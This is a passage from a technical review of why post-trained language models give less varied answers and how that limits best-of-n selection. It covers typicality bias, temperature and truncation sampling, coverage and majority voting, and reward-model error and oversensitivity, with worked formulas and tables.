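On MBPP, for example, diversity fell by 0.222 among all answers and by 0.138 among correct ones, so genuine narrowing accounts for 62% of the fall. The paper's summary gives this share as 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, under 10% for HumanEval and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure looks like a mistake, since 38% is the share due to the removal of errors.

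The HumanEval result should also be read with some caution. The method compares correct answers to the same problem, so it can only use problems with at least two correct answers. The base model rarely solves HumanEval problems, so its figure probably comes from a small and unusually easy subset.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of this similarity to the annotators who judge the answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect annotators to favour familiar text over equally good but less familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias.

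To represent familiarity they use the probability that a base model gives to the text, since the base model learned from a vast amount of ordinary writing. The reward then becomes

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

The first term is the answer's true usefulness, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. Reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The bias term contributes $\exp(\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}/\beta)$, which equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, and the noise cancels because it is the same for every answer to the prompt. This leaves

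$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 increases the lead of the most likely answer.

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
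| $\gamma = 2$ (bias as strong as the penalty) | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| $\gamma = 5$ (bias four times as strong) | 79% | 19% | 2% | 0.1% |

Without the bias, the four jokes would keep their original probabilities, because equal rewards do not change the proportions between answers. Typicality therefore breaks ties, and matters most in tasks such as creative writing, where many answers are about equally good. The bias is a reward-model error that more data from the same annotators would not remove. Best-of-n selection with such a reward model would favour the most familiar of several equally good candidates.

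Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

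This is good evidence that annotators favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing may also be more probable. One also cannot insert 0.57 directly into the formula to predict how far a model will narrow, because the test used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

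### Why a higher temperature recovers so little

If sharpening were the only problem, a higher temperature could reverse it. Sampling whole answers at a temperature of $\gamma$ would return the four jokes to their original probabilities, although it would also weaken the model's preference for better answers over worse ones. In practice, sampling software applies temperature to one token at a time, and a higher temperature makes poor tokens more likely as well as good alternatives.

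In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined these distributions in 14 language models. They call a token valid if at least one acceptable answer can follow from it, and they identify two ways the probabilities go wrong.

A model is *order-calibrated* if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one. It is *shape-calibrated*, which is a stricter condition, if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it. Suppose a user asks for a random US state and each word is one token. "New" begins four of the fifty names, so a shape-calibrated model gives it a probability of 8%, and gives "Texas" 2%.

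Real distributions tend to have a few very probable tokens followed by a long tail of improbable ones. For example, a model might give a raw score of 10 to one valid token, 5 to each of nine other valid tokens and −5 to each of 50,000 invalid ones. This model is order-calibrated, because it ranks every valid token above every invalid one, but its probability distribution is badly shaped.

| Temperature | Favourite token | Nine other valid tokens | All invalid tokens |
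|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| 1.3 | 60% | 11% | 29% |
| 2 | 3% | 3% | 94% |

A higher temperature moves probability away from the most likely token, and most of it goes to invalid tokens. At a temperature of 1.3, each invalid token is still very unlikely, but together they gain far more probability than the nine useful alternatives do.

Developers try to prevent this by cutting off the tail. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, top-p keeps enough of them to reach a fixed total probability, and min-p drops tokens that fall too far below the most probable one. In the example, keeping the top ten would solve the problem. But the right number changes with every token, and no fixed rule can supply it. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues supplied the correct number at each step of the US-state task, validity and diversity both reached their maximum. The model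 had ranked the valid tokens first, so order calibration does not always fail.

In open-ended writing, the model's ranking of possible next tokens is unreliable. The researchers had a Qwen model write a short story beginning with "In", forced it to continue with tokens from different ranks, and had a judge model score each story out of 10. The token ranked 507th completed the word "Inebriated" and led to a story that scored 10. The 508th was a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence, and its story scored 5. The token ranked 42,273rd, "cartoons", led to another 10. Any cut-off that keeps "cartoons" also keeps many bad tokens.

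To estimate how much this reduces diversity, the researchers restricted the first two steps of each answer to tokens that had passed the judge's test, then let the model continue normally. The average embedding distance between answers was 0.40. The highest averages from ordinary methods that kept at least 80% of answers valid were 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. Results varied widely between prompts, and the judge agreed with human annotators only 81% of the time, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

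Small losses accumulate over a long answer. If a safe cut-off keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, it keeps only 11% of the valid answers overall. Larger models did slightly better in the tests, but not by enough to remove the problem.

### How the explanations fit together

Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open which stage of training causes miscalibration. Their account is therefore compatible with narrow fine-tuning data, reward optimisation and typicality bias, any of which could leave too much probability on a few valid tokens.

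Typicality bias cannot directly explain Think's largest loss of diversity, which happened during fine-tuning, before any preference training. It might have contributed indirectly if it had already made the teacher models' answers less diverse, but nobody has tested that. The number of teachers cannot explain the loss that Kirk and colleagues measured between fine-tuning and RLHF. Several causes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on how developers trained the model.

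Researchers disagree more about whether the lost variety still exists in the model. The Olmo researchers conclude that changes at sampling time cannot solve the problem alone, while Zhang and colleagues recovered about two thirds of a base model's diversity in creative writing by asking for several answers with their probabilities. These results can be reconciled because asking for a list of answers changes the question, while turning off a model's reasoning or raising its temperature does not.

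Developers want some narrowing. A model loses nothing of value by always answering "150 minutes" when asked to convert two and a half hours to minutes. Narrowing does harm when it removes correct methods that would have worked on harder problems, or reasonable positions on a contested question, or when it makes the model repeat one wrong answer in every candidate.

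## How the spread of candidates limits the gain from best-of-n

If the scorer measures true quality perfectly, the gain from best-of-n depends only on the number of candidates and how much they differ in quality.

### The gain from n independent answers

Suppose the quality of a model's answers to one prompt follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the within-prompt spread. The quality of answer $j$ is then $q_j = \mu + \sigma z_j$, where $z_j$ is a standard normal draw (mean 0, standard deviation 1). All n answers have the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the best answer is the one with the largest $z_j$:

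$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j q_j\big] = \mu + \sigma k_n, \qquad k_n = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j z_j\big]$$

A single random answer has an expected quality of $\mu$, so the expected gain from selection is $\sigma k_n$.

For two answers, $k_n$ is easy to work out. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. Two standard normal draws have an expected average of 0 and an expected distance of $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 1.128, so $k_2$ is 0.564. For any n,

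$$k_n = \int z \, n\, \phi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{n-1}\, dz$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $z$. The largest draw is at $z$ when one of the n draws lands there and the other $n-1$ fall below it.

| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_n$ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.34 | 3.24 |

Each doubling of n takes twice as much compute as the one before and adds less quality. The gain is also proportional to the spread in quality among the candidates. If quality is measured out of 100 and the spread is 10 points, the best of 4 answers gains 10.3 points and the best of 16 gains 17.7. If post-training then halves the spread to 5 points, the best of 16 gains only 8.8, less than the best of 4 gained before.

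### When quality is not normally distributed

In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) use the same formula to predict the result of a large best-of-n run from a small one. They took two partial answers by a small Llama model to a competition maths problem, sampled 5,000 completions of each, and scored them with a reward model. The scores as a whole did not follow a normal curve, but their upper tail closely fit one, and only the upper tail matters for large n. Their $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are therefore those of the normal curve fitted to the tail. These scores are proxy rewards, and true quality could be distributed differently.

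The formula for normally distributed quality fails when each answer is either right or wrong. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, the spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and the gain from the best of $n$ answers is $1-(1-p)^n-p$. When $p$ is 1%, the spread is about 0.1, and the normal formula predicts a gain of 0.25 from 100 answers, but the actual gain is 0.62. When $p$ is 50%, the formula predicts a gain of 0.88 from 16 answers, although quality can rise by only 0.5.

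*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) proves a looser limit that holds for any distribution. It bounds the expected maximum of variables that have a mean of zero and no negative correlations. For n answers with equal spread $\sigma$, it caps the gain at $\sigma(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$. With 16 answers, the cap is 3.75 times the spread, about twice the value for a normal distribution. The cap is zero when the spread is zero, so best-of-n gains nothing if the answers don't vary in quality.

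### Why shared quality does not help

Now suppose that part of an answer's quality is common to all the candidates:

$$q_j = \mu + \sigma\big(\sqrt{r}\, c + \sqrt{1-r}\, e_j\big)$$

Here $c$ is one standard normal draw that applies to every candidate, and $e_j$ is a separate draw for each. Each answer still has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and any two answers have a correlation of $r$. The common part raises or lowers all the candidates equally, so it has no effect on which one is best, and its expected value is zero. That leaves

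$$\text{gain} = \sigma \sqrt{1-r}\; k_n$$

*The random analyst* (2026) splits the maximum in the same way for a researcher who chooses among several analyses, and points out that selection cannot increase the part common to all of them.

| Correlation between 16 candidates | Gain, in units of $\sigma$ | Independent candidates with a similar gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 6 |
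| 0.9 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | fewer than 2 |

At a correlation of 0.9, even 1,000 candidates gain only about as much as 4 independent ones.

The software samples each answer separately, so the answers are independent once the model, prompt and settings are fixed. The exception is when a model lists several answers in one response, because the earlier answers can affect the later ones. When researchers pool answers to many prompts, the quality of answers to the same prompt is correlated, because easy prompts tend to get better answers than hard ones.

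In such a pool, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the answers together, $r$ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts, and $\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$ is the within-prompt spread. The formula for correlated candidates is therefore the original formula with the within-prompt spread written as $\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$. If the pool has a standard deviation of 10 points and $r$ is 0.9, the within-prompt spread is 3.2 points, and choosing the best of 16 answers gains 5.6 points by either formula. Discounting the within-prompt spread again for correlation would count the correlation twice.

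*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) used a public log in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered each of 500 competition maths problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Across the whole pool, the correctness of two answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.40, which fell to about 0.0007 after accounting for each problem's difficulty. So when a model's answers to a prompt become alike, its distribution for that prompt is narrow, but its draws are still independent.

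### What the effective number of samples measures

Bay and Yearick also apply a formula from survey statistics. If answers to the same problem have a correlation of $\rho$, then n of them are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and never more than $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.4, 256 answers per problem are worth about 2.5.

That figure applies only to estimating a model's average accuracy on a benchmark. A 257th answer to the same problem gives little information about how the model does on other problems, so a researcher who wants a more precise average should add problems. Bay and Yearick state that the formula does not apply to coverage or selection, though people could easily misuse it for both.

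Suppose quality is normally distributed with a correlation of 0.4 between candidates. By the formula for the effective number of samples, 16 candidates are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones. But the expected gain from best-of-16 is $\sqrt{0.6} \times 1.77 = 1.37$ standard deviations, about the same as from 7 independent candidates. The two counts differ because shared difficulty makes an average less precise but cancels out when candidates are compared with each other. The gain also keeps growing with n, while the effective number of samples levels off at 2.5.

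### Repeated answers

Separate draws can produce the same answer more than once, and a duplicate gives the scorer nothing new to choose. The expected number of different answers among n draws is

$$\sum_i \big[1-(1-p_i)^n\big]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$.

Suppose a prompt has eleven possible answers of different quality. The *fixed* model always gives the sixth-best answer. The *peaked* model gives that answer 90% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The *even* model gives all eleven equally often. Each model generates 16 answers, and a perfect scorer picks the best.

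| | Fixed | Peaked | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers among the 16, on average | 1 | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| Selected answer is better than the sixth-best | 0% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| Selected answer is the best of the eleven | 0% | 15% | 78% |
| Win rate against one random answer from the same model | 50% | 77% | 93% |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0 | 1.05 | 1.75 |

The peaked model would need about 152 draws to match the even model's 78% chance of producing the best answer. But if its most likely answer were the best of the eleven, the peaked model would produce that answer on the first draw 90% of the time.

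### How far selection moves the distribution

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given answer $y$ when no two answers have the same score:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

$F(y)$ is the probability that a random answer scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns $y$ when all $n$ answers score no higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$. For the peaked model's favourite answer, $F(y)$ is 0.95 and $F^-(y)$ is 0.05, so best-of-16 returns it with probability $0.95^{16}-0.05^{16}$, or 44%.

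When answers are long, any exact text is very improbable and duplicates are rare. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, therefore treat the scores as continuous, which gives a simpler density:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = n\, Q(y)^{n-1}\, \pi(y)$$

Here $\pi$ is the original model and $Q(y)$ is the share of its answers that score below $y$. With 16 candidates, selection multiplies the probability of an answer at the median score by 0.0005, that of an answer at the 90th percentile by 3.3, and that of the highest-scoring answers by 16. Selection from n candidates makes an answer at most n times as likely, so an answer that the model almost never gives remains unlikely.

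The KL divergence between the two distributions is the average of the logarithm of that multiplier over the selected answers. The value of $Q$ for a selected answer is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, whose logarithm averages $-1/n$. The divergence is therefore

$$\log n + (n-1)\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\Big) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 0.64 for 4 candidates and 1.84 for 16. Researchers often use it to indicate how strongly best-of-n has selected.

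Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. If a model gives two answers with equal probability and one scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however many answers it samples, while the formula grows without limit. The formula depends only on n, so its value does not change when a model loses diversity. It gives 1.84 for the fixed, peaked and even models, although their true divergences are 0, 1.05 and 1.75.

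The error is small when no answer is likely to occur twice among the candidates. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is under 0.005 for 16 candidates and a $\delta$ of one in 100,000. Gui and colleagues argue that most language-model output meets this condition. Short factual answers are an exception because the model is likely to repeat them. When Beirami and colleagues tested a Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula gave a value well above their estimate of the true one, even at about 20 candidates.

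Both derivations assume that different answers get different scores. Suppose a model words the same correct answer in a thousand ways and a perfect scorer rates them all equally. If the software breaks ties at random, best-of-n reproduces the original distribution, so the true divergence is zero even though the texts all differ.

The selected answer's win rate also has a ceiling of $n/(n+1)$, or 94% for 16 candidates, because a random answer wins at least one in $n+1$ comparisons against the best of $n$ others. Ties count as half a win, so the fixed model's rate is 50%.

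### Coverage and the difficulty of problems

When every answer is either right or wrong, a perfect scorer picks a correct answer whenever the candidates include one. The accuracy of best-of-n then equals coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $\theta$ on each attempt, coverage for that problem is $1-(1-\theta)^k$.

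Two models with the same average accuracy can have different coverage. A model that solves every problem 50% of the time will solve about 94% of them at least once in four attempts. A model that solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time also has an average accuracy of 50%, but its coverage after four attempts is only 67%, because it solves almost all of the easy problems and 34% of the hard ones. Bay and Yearick prove that this kind of variation in difficulty always lowers coverage for a given average accuracy.

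Changing the prompt can make some problems easier for the model. Suppose one instruction leads the model to use algebra and another leads it to use a table. Algebra succeeds in 40% of attempts on half of the problems and never on the other half, and tables do the reverse. Average accuracy is 20% with either instruction. Ten attempts with the same instruction solve just under 50% of the problems at least once, because that approach never solves the other half. If the software picks an instruction at random for each attempt, every attempt has a 20% chance of success on any problem, and ten attempts solve 89% of the problems at least once.

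### The theorem on varied prompts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, prove a general version of this result under two conditions. First, changing the prompt must change the model's chance of failure on each problem that it can solve at all. The average absolute deviation of the log-probability of failure must be at least $\hat\mu_1$. Second, no single variation may be much worse than the ordinary prompt. If one variation were used for every attempt, the share of problems left unsolved must be at most $1+\epsilon$ times the share with the ordinary prompt.

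Let $P^N$ be the share of problems with no correct answer among $N$ attempts, and $P^\infty$ the share that remains unsolved however many attempts the model makes. Then

$$P^N_{\text{varied}} \le \frac{P^N_{\text{same}} - P^\infty_{\text{same}}}{1+C_N} + P^\infty_{\text{varied}}, \qquad P^\infty_{\text{varied}} \le P^\infty_{\text{same}}$$

The term $C_N$ grows at least in proportion to $\hat\mu_1^2 N/(1+\epsilon)$. Varied prompts can therefore reduce the share of problems that stay unsolved however large $N$ is, from 50% to 0 in the example with algebra and tables. They also make the remaining failures decrease faster as $N$ grows.

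The second condition is important because it rules out prompts that make the answers substantially worse. Wang and colleagues describe it as a guideline for choosing variations and recommend testing each kind of variation before using it.

### Experiments with varied prompts

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.6. In the control condition, the prompt was always the same. In the others, the prompt also included a short idea for solving the problem, which came from GPT-4o-mini, the older GPT-3.5-turbo, or a pool of four models that included both. The tests were 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, 100 competition problems from MATH and the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The table shows coverage after 100 attempts.

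| Source of the ideas | MMLU-Pro | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 73.0% | 90.9% |
| The same model | 83.5% | 76.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 80.0% | 74.0% | 92.1% |
| Four models | 87.0% | 79.0% | 95.1% |

The pool of four models gave the highest coverage and the least similar answers on all three tests. Its gains over the control were 8.5, 6.0 and 4.3 percentage points, or 17, 6 and 7 more problems solved. The paper reports these as relative gains of 10.8%, 8.2% and 4.7%. With so few problems, differences of one or two points mean little.

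The MMLU-Pro result is the hardest to interpret because its questions have up to ten options, so 100 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. An idea could therefore raise coverage by making the model less consistent, without helping it reason. Lucky guesses are much less likely on MATH and HumanEval, where the model has to produce a result or a working program.

Ideas from other models may also contain knowledge that GPT-4o-mini lacks. In a separate test, ideas from stronger models raised coverage further, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from their content. Having GPT-4o-mini generate its own ideas is the better test of variety, and this gave gains of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.4 points. In another comparison, on HumanEval, all the ideas came from the same source, and repeating a single idea gave noticeably lower coverage than using 50 or 100 different ones.

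Varying the prompt with text unrelated to the problem does not help. In a comparison of five kinds of added text, ideas directly relevant to the question gave the highest coverage. Loosely related ideas and rephrasings gave lower coverage, and unrelated ideas (such as flavours for baking) and exact repetitions of the question did no better than the ordinary prompt. On MBPP, problem-solving instructions raised coverage from 82.1% to 89.9%, while lines from the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" gave 81.6%.

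These results fit the theorem's two conditions. Repeating the question barely changes how the model approaches it, and irrelevant text can make individual answers worse without suggesting a better method.

### Finding a correct answer and selecting it

Most of these experiments measure coverage with a checker that has the correct answer or runs hidden tests. They show that varied prompts produce more correct candidates, but a system without such a checker still has to pick one.

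Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On MATH, it scored its own answers, and they counted a problem as solved if any of the ten highest-scored answers was correct. On HumanEval, they counted a program as correct if it passed at least one of ten tests the model had written. Varied prompts still helped by these standards. Neither experiment measured how often the top-scored answer was correct, and best-of-n selects only that answer.

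Majority voting returns the answer that occurs most often among the candidates. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers otherwise. As the number of attempts grows, coverage (the chance that at least one candidate is correct) approaches 100%, but the accuracy of majority voting falls from 30% toward zero because the most common answer is wrong. Varied prompts can cause this by shifting probability away from a correct answer that was previously the most common. Wang and colleagues found that varied prompts did not consistently improve majority voting on MATH.

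In the log that Bay and Yearick used, a single answer was correct about 27% of the time. With 256 answers per problem, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) reached 88%, but majority voting reached only 45% and gained little after about 64 answers. For about 43% of problems, then, the model had produced a correct answer that the vote did not return.

The 256 answers were also highly repetitive. Bay and Yearick calculated the effective number of different answers, $1/\sum_a p_a^2$, where $p_a$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $a$, and found a median of about 13. The same formula gives 1.2 for the peaked model and 11 for the even model.

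Voting can work better when the wrong answers vary. More than half of the attempts were correct on only 20% of the problems, yet voting solved 45%. On the other 25%, the correct answer won with less than half of the votes because the errors were spread over many results. Bay and Yearick predict that settings that spread answers more widely will raise the limit on voting, and they have published a plan for testing this but no results. The MATH experiment with varied prompts gives their prediction little support so far.

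Best-of-n with a reward model can pick an answer other than the most common one, since a single candidate wins if it scores higher than the other 255. A perfect scorer would have reached the full 88% on these problems. Bay and Yearick expect real reward models to fall between the vote and that limit, although they did not test one. A reward model that consistently overrates a particular kind of wrong answer could do worse than the vote.

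## How similar candidates lead selection to follow reward-model error

When candidates differ little in quality, errors in a real reward model's scores can lead it to pick a worse answer over a better one. A perfect scorer would never do this, though it would also gain little from choosing among similar candidates.

### Dividing the gain between quality and error

Write the proxy reward of answer $j$ as its true quality plus a reward-model error:

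$$r_j = q_j + \epsilon_j$$

Suppose again that quality is normally distributed with mean $\mu$, and write $a$ for the within-prompt spread. Suppose also that each answer has its own error, which is independent of quality and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $e$. The two variances add, so the proxy rewards have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a^2+e^2}$. Selecting the highest of n raises the proxy reward by

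$$\text{proxy gain} = k_n\sqrt{a^2+e^2}$$

where $k_n$ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, or 1.77 for 16 draws.

Only part of this is a gain in quality, because an answer can score highly either by being good or by being overrated. With normal distributions, an answer's expected quality rises in a straight line with its score. The slope is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is $a^2$, since the error is independent of quality, so

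$$\mathbb{E}[q_j - \mu \mid r_j] = \frac{a^2}{a^2+e^2}\,(r_j-\mu)$$

Applying this slope to the proxy gain leaves

$$\text{true gain} = \frac{k_n\,a^2}{\sqrt{a^2+e^2}}, \qquad \text{real share} = \frac{a^2}{a^2+e^2}$$

The real share is the fraction of the gain in proxy reward that is also a gain in true quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) derives the same ratio and calls it the "degree of overoptimization", although a higher value means less overoptimisation.

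The table gives the results for 16 candidates when $e$ is 0.5. The last column is the share of candidate pairs that the reward model ranks correctly.

| Within-prompt spread $a$ | Proxy gain | True gain | Gain in error | Real share | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 | 80% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 14% | 62% |
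| 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 0% | none to rank |

When the spread falls from 1 to 0.2, the true gain falls to a twelfth of its former value, but the proxy gain only halves. A developer who looks only at the proxy reward would still think selection was working well.

Under these assumptions, the true gain is never negative. But at a spread of 0.2, the developer generates 16 answers for a gain no larger than a perfect scorer would get from two or three.

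The reward model also overrates the selected answer more when the candidates are similar. At a spread of 0.2, it overrates that answer by 0.82 on average, twice as much as at a spread of 1. These errors may largely cancel out in fine-tuning if their cause differs from prompt to prompt, but if the reward model consistently overrates one feature, such as bold text, they all push the next model toward that feature.

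### Why accuracy depends on the candidates

Wen and colleagues also relate the real share to a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. They work out the relationship numerically, but for normal distributions it reduces to

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{a}{e}$$

Every row of the table uses the same reward model, but its accuracy falls from 85% to 62% as the candidates become more alike. Reward-model benchmarks usually consist of pairs in which one answer is assumed to be better, so a high benchmark score poorly predicts performance on nearly equal candidates.

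Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on the generating model's own answers predicted the results of best-of-n less well than accuracy on the original answers in RewardBench. The rank correlations were 0.64 for the model's own answers and 0.75 for RewardBench, a public benchmark whose answers come from several models. The experiment used ten reward models, each trained on preference data with a different share of its labels flipped. Each in turn served as the gold model while the others selected from up to 1,280 answers per prompt. This compared reward models with one another, not one reward model's accuracy on varied and on similar candidates.

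The same experiment also shows the limits of assuming that errors are independent of quality. With one gold model, true quality hardly fell as selection became stronger, which matches the formulas. With another, it fell noticeably for almost every proxy, which independent normal errors cannot explain.

### Errors that candidates share

The table keeps $e$ at 0.5 while the candidates become more alike in quality. But similar answers may also have similar errors. Suppose a reward model adds half a point to any answer longer than 200 words. If every candidate is that long, the half point has no effect on which one wins. Shared error cancels out just as shared quality does, so $e$ should include only the part of the error that differs between candidates.

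The real share can also be written as

$$\frac{1}{1+(e/a)^2}$$

so it depends only on the ratio of the two spreads. If the spread of quality falls from 1 to 0.2 and the spread of errors falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the real share is 80% again. The true gain is then 0.32 instead of 0.13. That is still far below 1.58, but only because there is less quality to gain.

The effect therefore depends on how the candidates are similar. The correct answers about minutes in set A are equal in quality, but they are worded differently, so the reward model's errors can vary a lot between them. The answers in set B vary widely in quality, and because they differ only in a number, there is little else to affect the score.

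Post-training may well reduce the spread of quality more than the spread of reward-model errors. The study of Olmo 3 found that variety in meaning fell much more than variety in wording. This is only suggestive, because variety in meaning is not the same as variety in quality, and the study did not measure reward-model errors.

If a reward model ranks every answer correctly, best-of-n picks the best candidate even when the scores differ by only a thousandth of a point. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas the size of each reinforcement learning update depends on the differences between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make reinforcement learning extremely slow if the scores of a model's likely answers have low variance. Their lower bound on training time scales with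 the inverse cube root of that variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the bound tenfold.

### Different scores for equally good answers

Real reward models often give different scores to equally good answers. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this oversensitivity. One of their examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. The table shows scores from Skywork V1, an open reward model.

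| Answer | Title won in 2019 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the same title as partners, but the reward model scores them 6.5 points apart. If the candidates were Djokovic, Cabal and Farah, best-of-n would always return Djokovic. That answer is correct, so selection does not reduce accuracy, but fine-tuning on it makes the model less likely to name Cabal or Farah. If the candidates were only Farah and Sock, best-of-n would return Sock, which is wrong.

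Viswanathan and colleagues measure two properties of a reward model. Let $u$ be true quality and $\tau$ a tolerance below which a score difference counts as a tie.

$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(r(y_1) > r(y_2)+\tau \,\big|\, u(y_1)>u(y_2)\big)$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\big(|r(y_1)-r(y_2)| \le \tau \,\big|\, u(y_1)=u(y_2)\big)$$

Discriminative ability is the chance that a better answer gets a clearly higher score. Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers tie.

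A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability at zero tolerance and still be oversensitive. Suppose quality comes in levels one point apart and each error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The better of two answers always scores higher, but equally good answers almost never get the same score. If scores within a tolerance of $\tau$ count as tied, equally good answers tie with probability $\tau(2-\tau)$, but the probability that an answer clearly beats one from the level below falls to $1-\tau^2/2$. A tolerance of two thirds of a point gives the highest average of these two probabilities, which are then 89% and 78%. Cut-offs halfway between the levels would group equally good answers together and separate the levels every time, but the developer would need to know where the levels are.

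The researchers measured oversensitivity in practice using the part of RewardBench 2 that has several correct answers per prompt. They tested four open reward models, setting the tolerance at 10% of each prompt's score range. They then repeated the test after grouping close scores with a method they call reward clustering.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, original | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, original | Specificity, clustered |
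|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

All four reward models nearly always scored correct answers above incorrect ones, but more than half of the time they gave different scores to equally good answers. The researchers treated all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all incorrect answers as equally bad, so some of the score differences counted as errors may reflect real differences in quality.

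### Treating close scores as ties

Reward clustering estimates how uncertain each score is by running the reward model four times on each answer, switching off a random 2% of the network's units each time, and measuring how much the score varies. From this it calculates the probability that two scores differ by less than a chosen limit. It groups answers so that this probability is above a minimum for every pair in a group, then replaces each answer's score with its group's rank.

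For Skywork V1, the limit was 10 points and the minimum probability was 80%. If each score for the tennis players had a standard deviation of 1.5, Djokovic and Hsieh would have a 93% chance of being within 10 points of each other, while Djokovic and Cabal would have a 3% chance. The method would put Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in the top group, and Cabal and Farah in the other group with the two wrong answers.

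Mixed groups like this one are the main risk. Skywork V1 scored every correct answer above every incorrect one for 99% of the prompts before clustering, but for only 74.5% afterwards. For GRM, the figure fell from 83% to 35%. Best-of-n would suffer only when an incorrect answer ended up in the top group, and these figures do not show whether that happened.

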